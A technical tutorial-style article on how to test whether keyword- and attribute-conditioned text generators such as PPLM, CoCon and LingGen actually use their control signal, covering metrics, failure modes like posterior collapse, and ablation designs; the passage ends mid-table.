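# Do keyword-conditioned language models use their control signal? How to test a text generator for ignoring its conditioning

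## What a control signal is and what it means for a model to use it

Controlled text generation means making a language model write text with a property chosen in advance, such as a topic, a positive tone or a set of words that must appear. The user gives the model some opening words to continue and a control signal that specifies the property. Because the model can write fluent prose with or without the signal, fluent output does not show whether the signal had any effect, and a test is needed to find out.

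A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token in view of the tokens before it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a whole text x as the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and draws again from the distribution given the longer text. Someone usually chooses the first few words, which are the opening text, s. Many papers call this the prompt or the prefix.

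*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gives a good example. Its method, PPLM, nudges a base model's internal activations at each token so that words from a chosen bag become more probable. A strength setting controls the size of the nudge, and at zero the output is that of the base model. Given the opening "The potato", the base model, GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, wrote a cheerful advertisement for gluten-free potato chips with six ingredients, ready in thirty minutes. With a bag of military words, including "ammunition", "battlefield" and "troops", the continuation became a news report about a "potato-sized monster" who commits a suicide bombing and kills a soldier. This pairing is useful for testing because text about potatoes seldom turns to soldiers. After an opening like "The general ordered", military text would be weak evidence that the bag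 had an effect.

Let c be the control signal. The aim is to sample a continuation x from p(x | c, s), so every next-token probability now depends on c as well as on s and the words already written. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (2022), a survey, distinguishes conditioning attributes, which come from outside the model, from the history of generated words, which is part of any text generation. The signal takes several forms, and most of them appear among the twelve systems that *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) compares.

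- A keyword list names words that the output itself should contain, for instance "meteor, planet, satellite, astronaut".
- A bag of words stands for a topic, and an output can be on topic without containing any particular word from the bag.
- A control code is a label, such as "Reviews" or "Horror" in the model of Keskar and colleagues, that stands before the text both in training and in use.
- A learned prefix is a set of trained vectors that stands before the text and steers a model whose own weights stay fixed.
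- An instruction states the property in ordinary language, in the same prompt as the opening text.
- A steering vector, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) defines it, is an embedding that biases the model away from one continuation and towards another when a program adds it to the model's hidden state.

### Ignoring the signal

A generator ignores its control signal if

p(x | c, s) = p(x | s) for every c.

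A model that ignores its control signal gives each continuation of a prompt the same probability under every signal, including the null signal, which is empty. If PPLM ignored its bags of words, it would continue "The potato" with the same mixture of snacks and recipes under the military bag, the religion bag and no bag.

The idea has a precedent in research on variational autoencoders, models that compress a text into a hidden code z and train a decoder to rebuild the text from it. When the decoder can also see all the previous words, it often "ignores the latent variable and simply becomes a language model" (*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, 2018). *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) writes this condition as p(x | z) ≈ p(x). *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* (2019) notes that a strong enough generator can make each token independent of z,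 given the tokens before it. This suggests that the problem arises especially in good models, because the better a model predicts text from the preceding words, the less a signal can add.

In statistical terms, a model ignores its control signal if its output is conditionally independent of the signal, given the opening text. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues, 2026) formally tests a hypothesis of the same form. Two models summarised speeches from the German Parliament, and for both, the summaries carried information about the speaker's faction or gender beyond what the speech contained. Such extra information counts as bias in a summary, whereas a control signal is meant to influence the output, but the same logic applies, with ignoring as the null hypothesis. Data can reject that hypothesis but never quite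 establish it, so a weak influence remains possible even when forty outputs show no visible difference.

The p(x | s) on the right-hand side of the definition need not be the base model. In PPLM the two are the same, because setting the strength to zero restores the base model exactly. But suppose a developer trains a model further on film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", and the resulting model writes lukewarm film reviews with either label or with none. Its output differs greatly from the base model's, even though it ignores the labels. Comparing it only with the base model would wrongly attribute the effect of the extra training to the labels.

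### Sensitivity, control and specificity

Rejecting the hypothesis that the model ignores c shows only sensitivity, which means that the output changes when c changes. A user wants control, which means that the output changes in the requested direction. For example, military text should be more probable with the military bag than without it. Crediting the method requires specificity, which means that the change depends on the content of c and would not result from an arbitrary disturbance of the same size.

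Two hypothetical generators show how these can differ. Each continues "The potato" a thousand times under each condition, and a reader sorts the results by subject. The table gives the percentage for each subject.

| Generator and subject | No bag | Military bag | Religion bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, about war | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| A, about religion | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| B, about war | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| B, about religion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

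Both generators are sensitive. Generator A fails on control because a programmer has mixed up the labels. Its response depends closely on which bag it gets, but every request produces the wrong subject. Generator B fails on specificity because any bag makes it switch from recipes to news copy, where wars are common. B is more dangerous in practice, because an experimenter who compared only the military bag with no bag would see war rise from 5 to 30 per cent and report success, missing the lack of specificity that the religion column shows.

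A real model can behave much like generator B. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors that stand for tasks with vectors of the same length that point in other directions. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and the four comparison vectors ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector reached 0.544, while three vectors built for other purposes scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector reached only 0.175, so vector length alone does not explain the Qwen result, but the effect was clearly not specific to the intended direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) calls this problem "attribution specificity" and examines which comparisons a researcher needs before attributing a change in output to a labelled direction.

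Sensitivity is the easiest of the three to display. Keskar and colleagues print continuations of the same opening under different codes. After "A knife", the code "Horror" produces a continuation about a screaming woman and a spider, while "Reviews" produces one about a satisfied customer, with a rating of 4.0. Holding s fixed and varying c is the right design, but single samples are weak evidence of sensitivity because two samples from the same distribution also differ.

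### Why fluent text is no evidence

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, list meeting the control condition and keeping up text quality as two separate demands on a system. Papers often measure quality by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) · ln p_M(x) )

where M is the language model that does the scoring. A perplexity of 40 means that M found the text, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among forty equally likely tokens. Lower values usually go with more fluent text.

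The signal c does not appear in this formula. A generator that ignores c and behaves like its base model gets the base model's perplexity, which is often better than that of a generator that follows c. In the PPLM evaluation, which covered seven topics and twenty openings, human annotators judged 46.9 per cent of the steered passages to be on topic, against 11.1 per cent of the unsteered ones. But the unsteered passages had better perplexity (39.85 against 43.62) and a better human rating for fluency (3.60 against 3.39 out of 5), so someone choosing by fluency would pick the generator that received no signal.

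Comparisons between methods also show that low perplexity does not imply good control. In tests by Lorandi and Belz, BOLT had the lowest perplexity under sentiment control, 17.0, but produced the requested sentiment only 63.6 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. GeDi had a perplexity of 98.9 and succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time. The three systems with the best sentiment control ranked fifth, sixth and seventh for perplexity. Perplexity can be unreliable even as a measure of fluency. The instruction-following model Falcon 40B had a perplexity above 3,000 but ranked in the middle on a measure that corrects for rare words.

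A model that produces broken text may still be using its control signal. When Dathathri and colleagues raised the control strength to 0.1 with a bag of science words, the prompt "The potato" led to the word "experiment" over and over. The output was useless, but the signal was clearly affecting it. Normal training metrics do not prove that a model uses its signal, since Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, saw them in a method whose outputs matched the request no more often than chance.

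Hand-picked samples have a different defect. They can match the signal because someone selected them, even if the model ignored it. Annotators found 4.4 per cent of unsteered GPT-2 passages to be about the military. At that rate, someone who draws fifty passages has about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one that would look like successful steering if published. The PPLM experiments on sentiment measured the effect of selection directly. Single unsteered samples had the requested sentiment 19.3 per cent of the time. Using a sentiment classifier to choose the best of ten unsteered samples raised this to 41.5 per cent, slightly more than the 39.6 per cent that steering achieved without selection.

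The military potato is itself a selected example. Dathathri and colleagues raised the strength two- or threefold for such odd pairings. In their main evaluation, which used the lower strength and plainer openings such as "In summary", steering and selection together got 27.2 per cent of passages onto the military topic. That is a real gain over 4.4 per cent, but far less than a reader would expect from the printed examples alone. *Conditioned Natural Language Generation using only Unconditioned Language Model* (2020) reuses the military topic and the potato opening, and openly presents "a few cherry-picked samples" next to its human evaluation. Because these samples were cherry-picked, they are not evidence of how often the method works.

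Liang and colleagues mention customer service, where replies should keep a positive tone. If the tone control does nothing, replies will still sound pleasant as long as the base model produces pleasant text anyway. The failure will appear when an angry customer's message pulls the reply toward a negative tone.

A control method that ignores its signal can also mislead researchers. A paper may report that the method keeps text fluent and varied, or that it works with any topic, when those findings describe the base model. Later papers then use the method as a baseline and measure their own progress against it. After rerunning the twelve systems under the same conditions, Lorandi and Belz concluded that published claims in this field may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

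## Where the control signal enters the model and how it gets lost

A control signal can enter a generator as extra input, as a change to the model's internal activations, as a change to the scores of possible next words, or as part of the text itself. The point of entry determines which setting switches the signal off and what is left when it is off. Most of the methods below date from 2019 to 2023 and steer GPT-2. They are obsolete as practical tools, since users of current models usually type the request into the prompt. But new papers still use them as baselines, and the part that carries the signal is easy to identify in each method.

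### Control codes and learned prefixes

GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, which connect tokens through a step called attention. Each token has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To process a token with query q, the model compares q with the key k of every token up to that point, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and averages the values v with those weights:

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

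A control code is a token at the start of the text, so every later token can attend to it. But if the attention weight on the code is close to zero in every layer, the code has almost no effect, and the architecture doesn't prevent this.

The control-code model of Keskar and colleagues has no strength setting. Leaving the code out is a poor null signal because the model always had a code in training, so a prompt without one is unfamiliar input. The list of codes is also fixed. Dathathri and colleagues found matching codes for five of their seven topics, but none for the military or space.

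A learned prefix replaces the code with trained vectors. A close relative is the pseudo self-attention that Ziegler, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Encoder-Agnostic Adaptation for Conditional Language Generation*. A small network encodes the signal as a matrix X, and two new weight matrices, U_k and U_v, turn X into keys and values that stand ahead of those of the text Y:

PSA(X, Y) = softmax( (Y W_q) [X U_k ; Y W_k]ᵀ ) [X U_v ; Y W_v]

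The semicolons mean stacking, and the W matrices come from the base model. Ziegler and colleagues note that the model "can immediately utilize or ignore this history". If the base model's weights stay fixed, removing the prefix restores the base model exactly. But Ziegler and colleagues also retrained GPT-2's weights, so removing their extra keys would leave a model that has learned the training data's style.

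They tested this on film reviews, with a single positive-or-negative bit as the signal. A classifier found the requested sentiment in 92.3 per cent of the best design's outputs, where chance is 50 per cent. The figure was 72.7 per cent when the signal entered only after all the pre-trained layers, and 65.1 per cent when a separate model's scores were combined with GPT-2's at the end. Perplexity was a weak indicator of this difference, at 34.8 for the best design and 39.7 and 38.3 for the other two.

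*LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) is a current example of this route. It takes up to forty numerical targets, such as word count or number of clauses, condenses them into one vector, and adds that vector to the embedding of the token that marks the beginning of the text. With this design, the mean squared error between requested and measured values, in standardised units, was 0.90. Adding the vector to the final word scores instead gave an error of 1.31. Adding it to every token gave 3.52 and a perplexity above 700, so that version did not produce fluent text.

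On this squared-error scale, two unrelated texts from the same distribution differ by 2, and the uncontrolled base model scored 2.00. But a generator that ignored its targets and always wrote text with average properties would score about 1, so the squared error alone does not show that LingGen uses its signal. The error in total word count is better evidence. It fell from 14.1 words in the uncontrolled model to 1.8 in LingGen, far lower than a generator could achieve by always writing text of average length.

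### CoCon: a content text as extra keys and values

Chan, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *CoCon*, use a stretch of ordinary text as the control signal, for example a phrase whose content should turn up in the output. They cut GPT-2 after its seventh layer and insert one trained block there, leaving GPT-2's own weights alone. The first seven layers process both the content text and the text so far. The new block then computes keys and values for each and joins them:

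K′ = [K_content ; K_text], V′ = [V_content ; V_text]

Attention runs over the joint set, and the remaining layers of GPT-2 turn the result into next-token scores.

A content bias, τ, sets the strength. The program adds τ to every attention score that belongs to the content text before turning the scores into weights. If the content would have received a share m of the attention, its new share is

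m e^τ / (m e^τ + 1 − m)

With m = 0.2, a bias of 5 raises the share to 97 per cent, and a bias of −5 lowers it to about 0.2 per cent. Setting τ to zero therefore does not switch the signal off. Only a very large negative bias does, and even then the text passes through the trained block, so the result may not match plain GPT-2.

The block learns from texts that GPT-2 itself wrote. Chan and colleagues split each text into a beginning, xᵃ, and an ending, xᵇ, and give the block the ending as its content. The self-reconstruction loss is

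L_self = − Σ log p(xᵢ | c = xᵇ, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

summed over the tokens of the ending. Since many endings could follow a given beginning, the block has a strong reason to use the content. To keep the task from becoming trivial, a mask hides the very token that the block must predict next. The mask may not hide it completely, because the seven layers have already mixed information from each content token into the positions after it.

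The null-content loss has the same form, with an empty token in place of xᵇ. It teaches the block to continue the opening text fluently without any content. Because the block sees the empty token in training, the token also allows a fair comparison later. A third loss covers content and opening text from different sources. The block first continues the beginning of one text, using the ending of a second text as content. It then has to recover the second text's ending, using that text's beginning as the opening text and the continuation it just wrote as content. A fourth loss trains the outputs' internal representations to resemble those of real samples.

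### PPLM: following a gradient

PPLM trains nothing in the language model. It works on the cache, H, in which a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For each new token, the method of Dathathri and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the text so far and produces a next-token distribution.
2. An attribute model computes log p(a | x), a score for how well this distribution fits the requested attribute a.
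3. The program computes the gradient of that score with respect to H, which is the direction in which a small change of H raises the score fastest, and moves H that way. It repeats this three to ten times.
4. The model runs again with the altered cache and produces a modified distribution, p̃.
5. The program combines p̃ with the unmodified distribution p and draws the next token.

For a bag of words w₁, …, wₖ, the attribute score is the log of the summed probabilities of the words:

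log p(a | x) = log( p(w₁) + … + p(wₖ) )

The change to the cache, ΔH, starts at zero and grows by

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where g is the gradient, γ controls how far the program normalises its length, and α is the step size. With α at zero the cache never moves towards the attribute.

Left alone, such steps soon produce nonsense that happens to score well. Two safeguards tie the output to the base model. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the modified and unmodified distributions, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals zero only when they match. Dathathri and colleagues usually gave this penalty a weight of 0.01. The other is geometric-mean fusion, in which the program samples from

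p_final ∝ p̃^γ_gm · p^(1 − γ_gm)

with a fusion weight γ_gm between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the base model gives "troops" a probability of 0.001 and the altered cache raises it to 0.1. Before rescaling, a fusion weight of 0.9 gives 0.063, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.01. At a weight of 0 the factor p̃⁰ equals one for every word, and p_final is simply p. The base model then writes the text however far the gradient has moved the cache. An experimenter who raises the step size while this weight sits near zero will see no effect and may blame the wrong part.

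Changing the cache also affects words outside the bag. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first word from the bag, "laws". Recent steering-vector methods also change activations, but they add a precomputed vector instead of computing a gradient at every token, which takes much less compute.

### Shifting the word scores

A simpler method changes the model's next-word scores directly and leaves its activations alone. Raising the scores of only the words in the bag does not make related words more likely. Dathathri and colleagues tested this method as a baseline, and annotators judged 35.7 per cent of its passages to be on topic, compared with 47.8 per cent for PPLM with selection among samples.

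Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, spread the shift over related words. Their method, Keyword2Text, gives each candidate word y a new score based on its similarity to a keyword w:

score′(y) = log p(y | text so far) + λ · max(0, cos(y, w))

The cosine compares the two words' GloVe vectors, which are learned from text and represent word meanings. Adding to a log-probability multiplies the probability, so with λ = 5, a word with a similarity of 0.6 becomes about twenty times as likely before rescaling. Setting λ = 0 leaves the base model's scores unchanged.

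In its strict version, the program raises λ exponentially as the text grows, drops each keyword from the list once it has appeared, and returns to the ordinary scores when the list is empty. If only enough room remains for the missing keywords, λ becomes infinite and the program writes them regardless of what the base model predicts. The program therefore guarantees that every keyword appears, so whether the words fit has to be judged from the quality of the surrounding text. Carlsson, Öhman and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Grained Controllable Text Generation Using Non-Residual Prompting*, found that Keyword2Text included 84.5 per cent of the requested words by their count, which matches word forms differently, but scored only 49 out of 100 for common sense. GPT-2 with a plain instruction included 72.2 per cent of the words and scored 68.5 for common sense.

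Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, let an optimiser find the shifts. At position t in a text of L tokens, the scores are

yₜ = yₜ(model) + (1 − t/L) · bₜ

where bₜ is a vector with one adjustable bias per word in the vocabulary. The program generates the whole text, computes an "energy" that is low when the text shares words with the keyword list and reads fluently, adjusts the biases to lower the energy, and generates again. The factor 1 − t/L shrinks the later biases because early changes already carry forward through the text. With all biases at zero, the base model writes alone. The loop stops when the text meets the request or when it reaches an iteration limit, and in the second case a text can come out with the request unmet.

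Liu and colleagues report 100 per cent success on topics, but they counted a text as a success if it contained at least one of four keywords. When they required all the words from lists averaging 4.5 words, coverage was still 99.2 per cent, though the text was less fluent. They list control with more than three keywords as a weakness.

### Starting from the keywords

BART is a model with an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes one. *Parallel Refinements for Lexically Constrained Text Generation with BART* (He, 2021) points out that feeding keywords to the encoder does not guarantee that the decoder will use them. Constrained BART (CBART), which builds on BART, avoids this problem by using the keywords as the first draft.

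In CBART, the encoder labels each token of the draft "copy", "replace" or "insert before". The program puts a blank in place of each "replace" token and before each "insert before" token. The decoder then fills all the blanks at once to produce the next draft, and the process repeats until a pass leaves the draft unchanged. From the keywords "lovely, time, forever, try", the first pass produced "this lovely experience time and forever to try", and the third produced a passable restaurant review. Xingwei He trained the model to restore real sentences after deleting some words and swapping 15 per cent of the remaining tokens for others.

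During generation the program is not allowed to blank out a keyword, so every keyword stays in the text. There is no strength setting, and an empty keyword list leaves the model with an empty draft. As with the strict version of Keyword2Text, counting keywords tests only the program. The words between the keywords show whether the model took the keywords into account. In tests by Carlsson and colleagues, POINTER, an earlier method that also inserts text around keywords, included 98 per cent of the requested words, but given "ride, scooter, shirt, wear" it began "you can ride: the scooter, a t t shirt".

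### Posterior collapse

Apart from programs that force words in, all these routes leave room for the signal to go unused. The best-studied case is the variational autoencoder, whose decoder is meant to rebuild a sentence from a code z but often relies on the previous words instead. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, studied how this comes about in training. The encoder maps a sentence x to a distribution q(z | x) over codes, and training maximises

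E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes any information the code carries about the sentence, and is zero only when q(z | x) equals the fixed distribution p(z), so that the code carries none. Since the previous words usually suffice for good predictions, using the code raises the penalty more than it improves reconstruction, at least early in training.

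In nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' plain training runs, the KL term went to zero. This outcome is called posterior collapse because "posterior" is the statistical name for q. By their account, random variation in the sampled codes disturbs the decoder at first, so it learns to ignore the codes and improves by using the previous words. Almost no training signal then reaches the encoder, and the codes never become useful.

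They found two partial remedies. KL annealing sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero at the start of training and raises it gradually, so that the encoder can learn informative codes before it is penalized for them. Word dropout replaces some of the previous words with an "unknown" token, which makes the decoder need the code. Even with these remedies, the model gained little from the code on standard text. Its total loss per sentence was 101, of which 2 was the KL penalty, against 100 for a plain language model. When they hid all previous words, the decoder had to rely more on the code. The KL penalty rose to 15, and the total loss was 125, against 135 for a language model that also could not see the previous words.

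*Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports the same collapse when the KL penalty is too large. Without annealing, different latent codes produced nearly the same sentences.

Training does not penalize a model for using control codes or keyword lists, but using them can reduce the loss very little. A positive-or-negative label carries at most one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. Spread over a 400-token film review, that is 0.0017 nats per token. For a model with a perplexity of 35, perfect use of the label would lower perplexity by only about 0.06, and by less if the review's opening words already reveal the sentiment. A developer watching the training loss could easily miss the difference between a model that uses the label and one that ignores it.

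### Masking the attributes in training

Word dropout hides the text so that the model has to use the signal. Elgaar and Amiri instead hide parts of the signal. For each training example, LingGen draws a share x of the forty attributes to mask, with probability density

p(x) = b / (1 − 2^−b) · 1 / (x + 1)^(b+1), for x between 0 and 1

With the chosen value of b = 5, about three quarters of the examples lose at most 30 per cent of their attributes, and one in ten loses more than half. The model can no longer depend on one fixed combination of attributes and has to work with whichever ones it receives.

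Masking at a varying rate lowered the error from 1.01 without masking to 0.90, whereas a fixed rate of 0.3 raised it to 1.13. The varying rate also gave lower error than no masking with two other base models, Pythia and GPT-2. The gain is modest, and it shows better handling of incomplete requests more than a fix for ignored ones, because the model trained without masking also followed its targets. Masking does expose the model to sparse signals in training, but this schedule almost never produces an empty signal by hiding all forty attributes.

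### Distance from the signal

A control signal at the start of the text competes for attention with every token after it. If a model attended equally to every token, a five-token prefix would receive 20 per cent of the attention after twenty further tokens and 1 per cent after about five hundred. Real models distribute attention unequally, and a trained model can keep attending to a distant control code, but only if it has learned to do so.

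Carlsson and colleagues describe a prompt's influence as falling with distance, and their results fit this. When instructed to use certain words, GPT-2 Large included 70.9 per cent of them in one sentence and 72.2 per cent in 32 tokens. From this small increase, they infer that the instruction quickly lost its influence. Another possible reason is that the model treated the task as finished after one sentence. When it also had to continue a three-sentence context, coverage fell to 57 per cent, although people had written the contexts so that the requested words would be likely to follow. The context may have drawn attention away from the instruction as well as increasing its distance from the output.

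To keep the model from losing the instruction, non-residual prompting presents it again at every step. A copy of GPT-2 turns the instruction into keys and values. The base model then processes each new token twice. It updates its cache in a pass without the instruction and predicts the next token in a pass with it. The instruction never enters the cache, so the program can change or remove it at any point. Once all the requested words have appeared, the program removes it. A trained adjustment makes the instruction's keys and values work at any position in the text.

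Coverage rose to 98.4 per cent without a context and 96.9 per cent with one. Without the position adjustment, it was 95.6 per cent without a context but 6.2 per cent with one, and the text became incoherent. A test that used only short prompts would have missed this failure. GPT-2 is unusually sensitive to changes in position. When Carlsson and colleagues started its position count at one instead of zero, it produced "was was was" in response to a sentence about a walk in the park. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how far an instruction's influence extends in a current model.

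### What pre-training leaves behind

Another remedy is to bias attention towards the signal, as CoCon's τ does. Kew and Sennrich (2023), in *Uncovering Hidden Consequences of Pre-training Objectives in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, retested a method of this kind. The method averages the encodings of a few example phrases, such as questions, appends the result to the encoded input of a dialogue model, and biases attention towards it. This made BART generate more questions but had hardly any effect on T5, a similar model with different pre-training.

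To find the reason, Kew and Sennrich trained small models that differed only in the pre-training task. With BART's task, which is to restore a damaged text in full, the signal raised the share of questioning replies by 9.7 percentage points. With T5's task, which is to write out only the missing pieces, the signal lowered the share by 7.1 points. They suggest that full restoration teaches a model to carry properties of its input into its output, which the control method relies on. The T5-style model reacted to the signal in the wrong direction, so an attention bias can make a model sensitive to the signal without giving control over its output.

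Requesting positive replies worked with every pre-training task, and even without pre-training, perhaps because tone already carries over from input to reply in the dialogue data. So success in controlling one attribute is weak evidence that control will work for another. The models had at most 140 million parameters, and Kew and Sennrich do not extend their conclusion to large models.

### Bags with one common word

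PPLM can follow its signal exactly and still lose most of what the user meant, because the bag objective adds up the probabilities of the words. Its gradient is

∇ log Σᵢ pᵢ = Σᵢ (pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ) · ∇ log pᵢ

so each word pulls in proportion to its current share of the total. If "war" has a probability of 0.01 and "grenade" 0.0001, "war" accounts for 99 per cent of the pull. The easiest way to raise the sum is to make the commonest word commoner still, and if that word is ordinary enough, the text may contain it without being about the topic. The objective also keeps no record of which words have appeared, so repeating one word satisfies it as well as using them all.

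This may help explain why PPLM included only 13.3 per cent of the requested words in tests by Carlsson and colleagues. Their own explanation points to the small bags of words and PPLM's smaller base model. Keyword2Text avoids the problem by dropping each keyword once it has appeared.

### Signals that never arrive

The simplest failure is a programming error. A script might cut off a long input and lose the keywords, load a model without its trained prefix, or leave an attention mask over the signal. LingGen learned to generate text with missing attributes, so it would still produce fluent text if an attribute mask were left on by mistake. No error message appears, because the base model can run without the signal.

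Before generating any text, a programmer can check whether the signal reaches the model by giving it the same opening text with two very different signals and comparing the next-token probabilities. If the probabilities are identical to the last digit, the signal is probably not reaching the model, because even a signal the model has learned to disregard usually changes them slightly. For methods that act after the model has computed its probabilities, such as Keyword2Text, the comparison has to use the final scores.

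## Removing, swapping and randomising the signal

The simplest way to test a control signal is to change it and compare the outputs. The table lists the changes roughly in order from least to most work. The opening text, sampling settings and random seed should stay the same, so that only the signal differs between two runs.

| Change to the signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
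| Another signal with the same seed, on a few openings | Whether the signal reaches the model at all | Whether the effect is large or goes the right way |
| Null signal | How much having a signal changes the output | Whether the signal's content matters |
| Swapped signal from another test item | Whether the output follows the content | Whether the method does better than the base model |
| Opposite signal | Whether the effect goes in the requested direction | Which of the two signals does the work |
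| Random signal of matched length or size | How much any signal of that size would do | Whether a meaningful but wrong signal would do more |
| Strength raised from zero | Whether the effect grows, and where the text breaks down | Whether another signal would give the same curve |

### The same seed with a different signal

To draw a token, a program can take a random number between 0 and 1, add up the vocabulary's probabilities in a fixed order, and choose the token that takes the total past that number. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. Suppose the first candidates after "The potato" are "chip", with probability 0.40, and "plant", with 0.35. If the random number is 0.38, the program writes "chip". With the same random number, it would write "plant" if a bag of science words lowered the probability of "chip" to 0.37, but would still write "chip" if the bag lowered it only to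 0.39.

Identical texts therefore mean that the two distributions are equal or nearly so. If a signal changed one token choice in a hundred, two texts of 100 tokens would still match 37 per cent of the time, but ten such pairs would all match less than once in 20,000 attempts. If ten openings each give token-for-token identical output under very different signals, the signal is almost certainly not reaching the model.

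A change in the text is weak evidence that the model follows its control signal, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Dathathri and colleagues show continuations of "The potato" generated with a science bag of words at step sizes of 0.0001 and 0.001. The two passages diverge after their first sixteen words, but neither is noticeably more scientific.

The experimenter should first generate text twice with the same signal, since rounding differences on parallel hardware can change the text even when nothing else has changed. A method that draws extra random numbers, for instance to produce several candidates, also shifts the random sequence, which can make texts differ even if the signal has no effect.

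To judge the size of an effect, an experimenter can compare it with the effect of a new seed. Panaccione, Lomurno and Matteucci (2026), in *One, No One and One Hundred Thousand CTs*, do this for programs that generate three-dimensional chest scans from radiology reports. They edit one finding in a report, generate scans from both versions with the same three seeds, and compute

θ = Σᵢ ‖μᵢ′ − μᵢ‖² / Σᵢ (vᵢ + vᵢ′)

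Here μᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance over seeds for report i, and the primes mark the edited version. A value above 1 means the edit shifts the average scan more than scans vary across seeds. With three seeds, sampling noise alone would give a value of about one third, so Panaccione and colleagues subtract it. They apply the ratio to anatomy far from the edit, where it should be near zero. For text, the ratio could use word counts or sentence embeddings, and it should be large for the requested property.

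### Why removal alone is weak evidence

If the output looks the same with a null signal as with a real one, the signal does nothing useful. But a difference between the two outputs can have several causes.

An empty signal may be unlike anything in the training data, as a missing control code is. The version with the signal then looks better only because the other version was given unfamiliar input. Removing a keyword list also makes the input shorter and changes its format. Removing a whole module takes away its parameters and computation along with the signal, so any effect of the extra training counts as an effect of control.

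CoCon's null-content loss trains it on an empty token, so replacing the content with that token keeps the inserted block in place without giving the model unfamiliar input. But Chan and colleagues' main comparison was with plain GPT-2, which lacks both the content and the block.

The CoCon evaluation paired openings with content texts of 5, 10 or 20 tokens from unrelated passages and generated 3,000 outputs per system. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-2 scored 0.22 and CoCon 2.76. On METEOR, another overlap measure, the scores were 6.14 and 21.5. GPT-2 lacks CoCon's trained block, but this only slightly weakens the conclusion that CoCon uses the content text, because a block without access to that text could match its phrases only by luck. The missing block matters more for fluency, where CoCon's perplexity was 70.8 against GPT-2's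 105.7, because the comparison can't separate the effect of the content from that of the block.

The ablations in the same experiment removed training losses, and every version still received the content text:

| Version | BLEU-4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoCon | 2.76 | 70.8 |
| Without cycle loss | 3.30 | 150.8 |
| Without null-content loss | 4.44 | 73.2 |
| Without adversarial loss | 4.47 | 68.7 |

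All three removals increased the overlap with the content text. The null-content loss seems to weaken the signal, perhaps because it trains the block to work without content. These ablations test what each loss contributes to training, not whether CoCon uses its signal.

### Removing one signal among several

In *DIFFUSEMP*, Bi, Shen and colleagues (2023) removed the control signals one at a time from DiffusEmp, a system that writes sympathetic replies in a conversation. DiffusEmp is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole reply over many steps. It receives three kinds of signal. A communication mechanism describes the whole reply, for example as exploring the speaker's feelings. An intent, such as questioning or consoling, applies to each sentence. A semantic frame gives the general category of a single word, such as "Animals" for "dog".

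Bi and colleagues removed a signal by deleting it from the input, along with its rows and columns in the mask that determines which tokens can influence which others. The table gives the percentage of replies with the requested mechanism and intent and, for frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. DiffuSeq is a diffusion model of the same size that receives no control signals.

| Version | Mechanism | Intent | Frames |
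|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 92.4 | 84.2 | 52.8 |
| Without mechanism | 89.3 | 83.8 | 52.9 |
| Without intent | 92.2 | 47.9 | 52.6 |
| Without frames | 89.7 | 83.1 | 22.5 |
| DiffuSeq | 59.2 | 28.6 | 17.3 |

Removing the intent lowers intent accuracy by 36 points and leaves the other two scores almost unchanged. Removing the frames has a similarly specific effect. Together, the two results are stronger evidence that the model uses its control signal than a single removal would be, because if unfamiliar input had disrupted the model generally, all three scores would probably have fallen.

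When signals overlap, removing one at a time can make each look dispensable. Removing the mechanism signal lowers the score by only 3 points, but DiffuSeq scores 33 points below the full system, so the remaining signals must carry most of the same information. In one printed example, the frame sequence ends in a question mark, which reveals that the reply should include a question. An experimenter should also remove all the signals together.

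### PPLM's four-way ablation

PPLM can use its signal twice, first in the gradient steps and then in reranking, where the program generates ten passages and keeps those that the attribute model scores highest. A comparison of the complete method with GPT-2 would combine the two effects. Dathathri and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations:

- B is the base model, sampled once.
- BR is the base model with reranking of ten samples.
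- BC uses the gradient and samples once.
- BCR uses both the gradient and reranking.

BR, BC and BCR started from the same random seeds, and B used the seeds of the passages chosen in BCR. Annotators compared passages in pairs without knowing which version had produced them, and could answer "both" or "neither". The table gives the percentage of passages they judged to have the requested property.

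| Requested property | B | BR | BC | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
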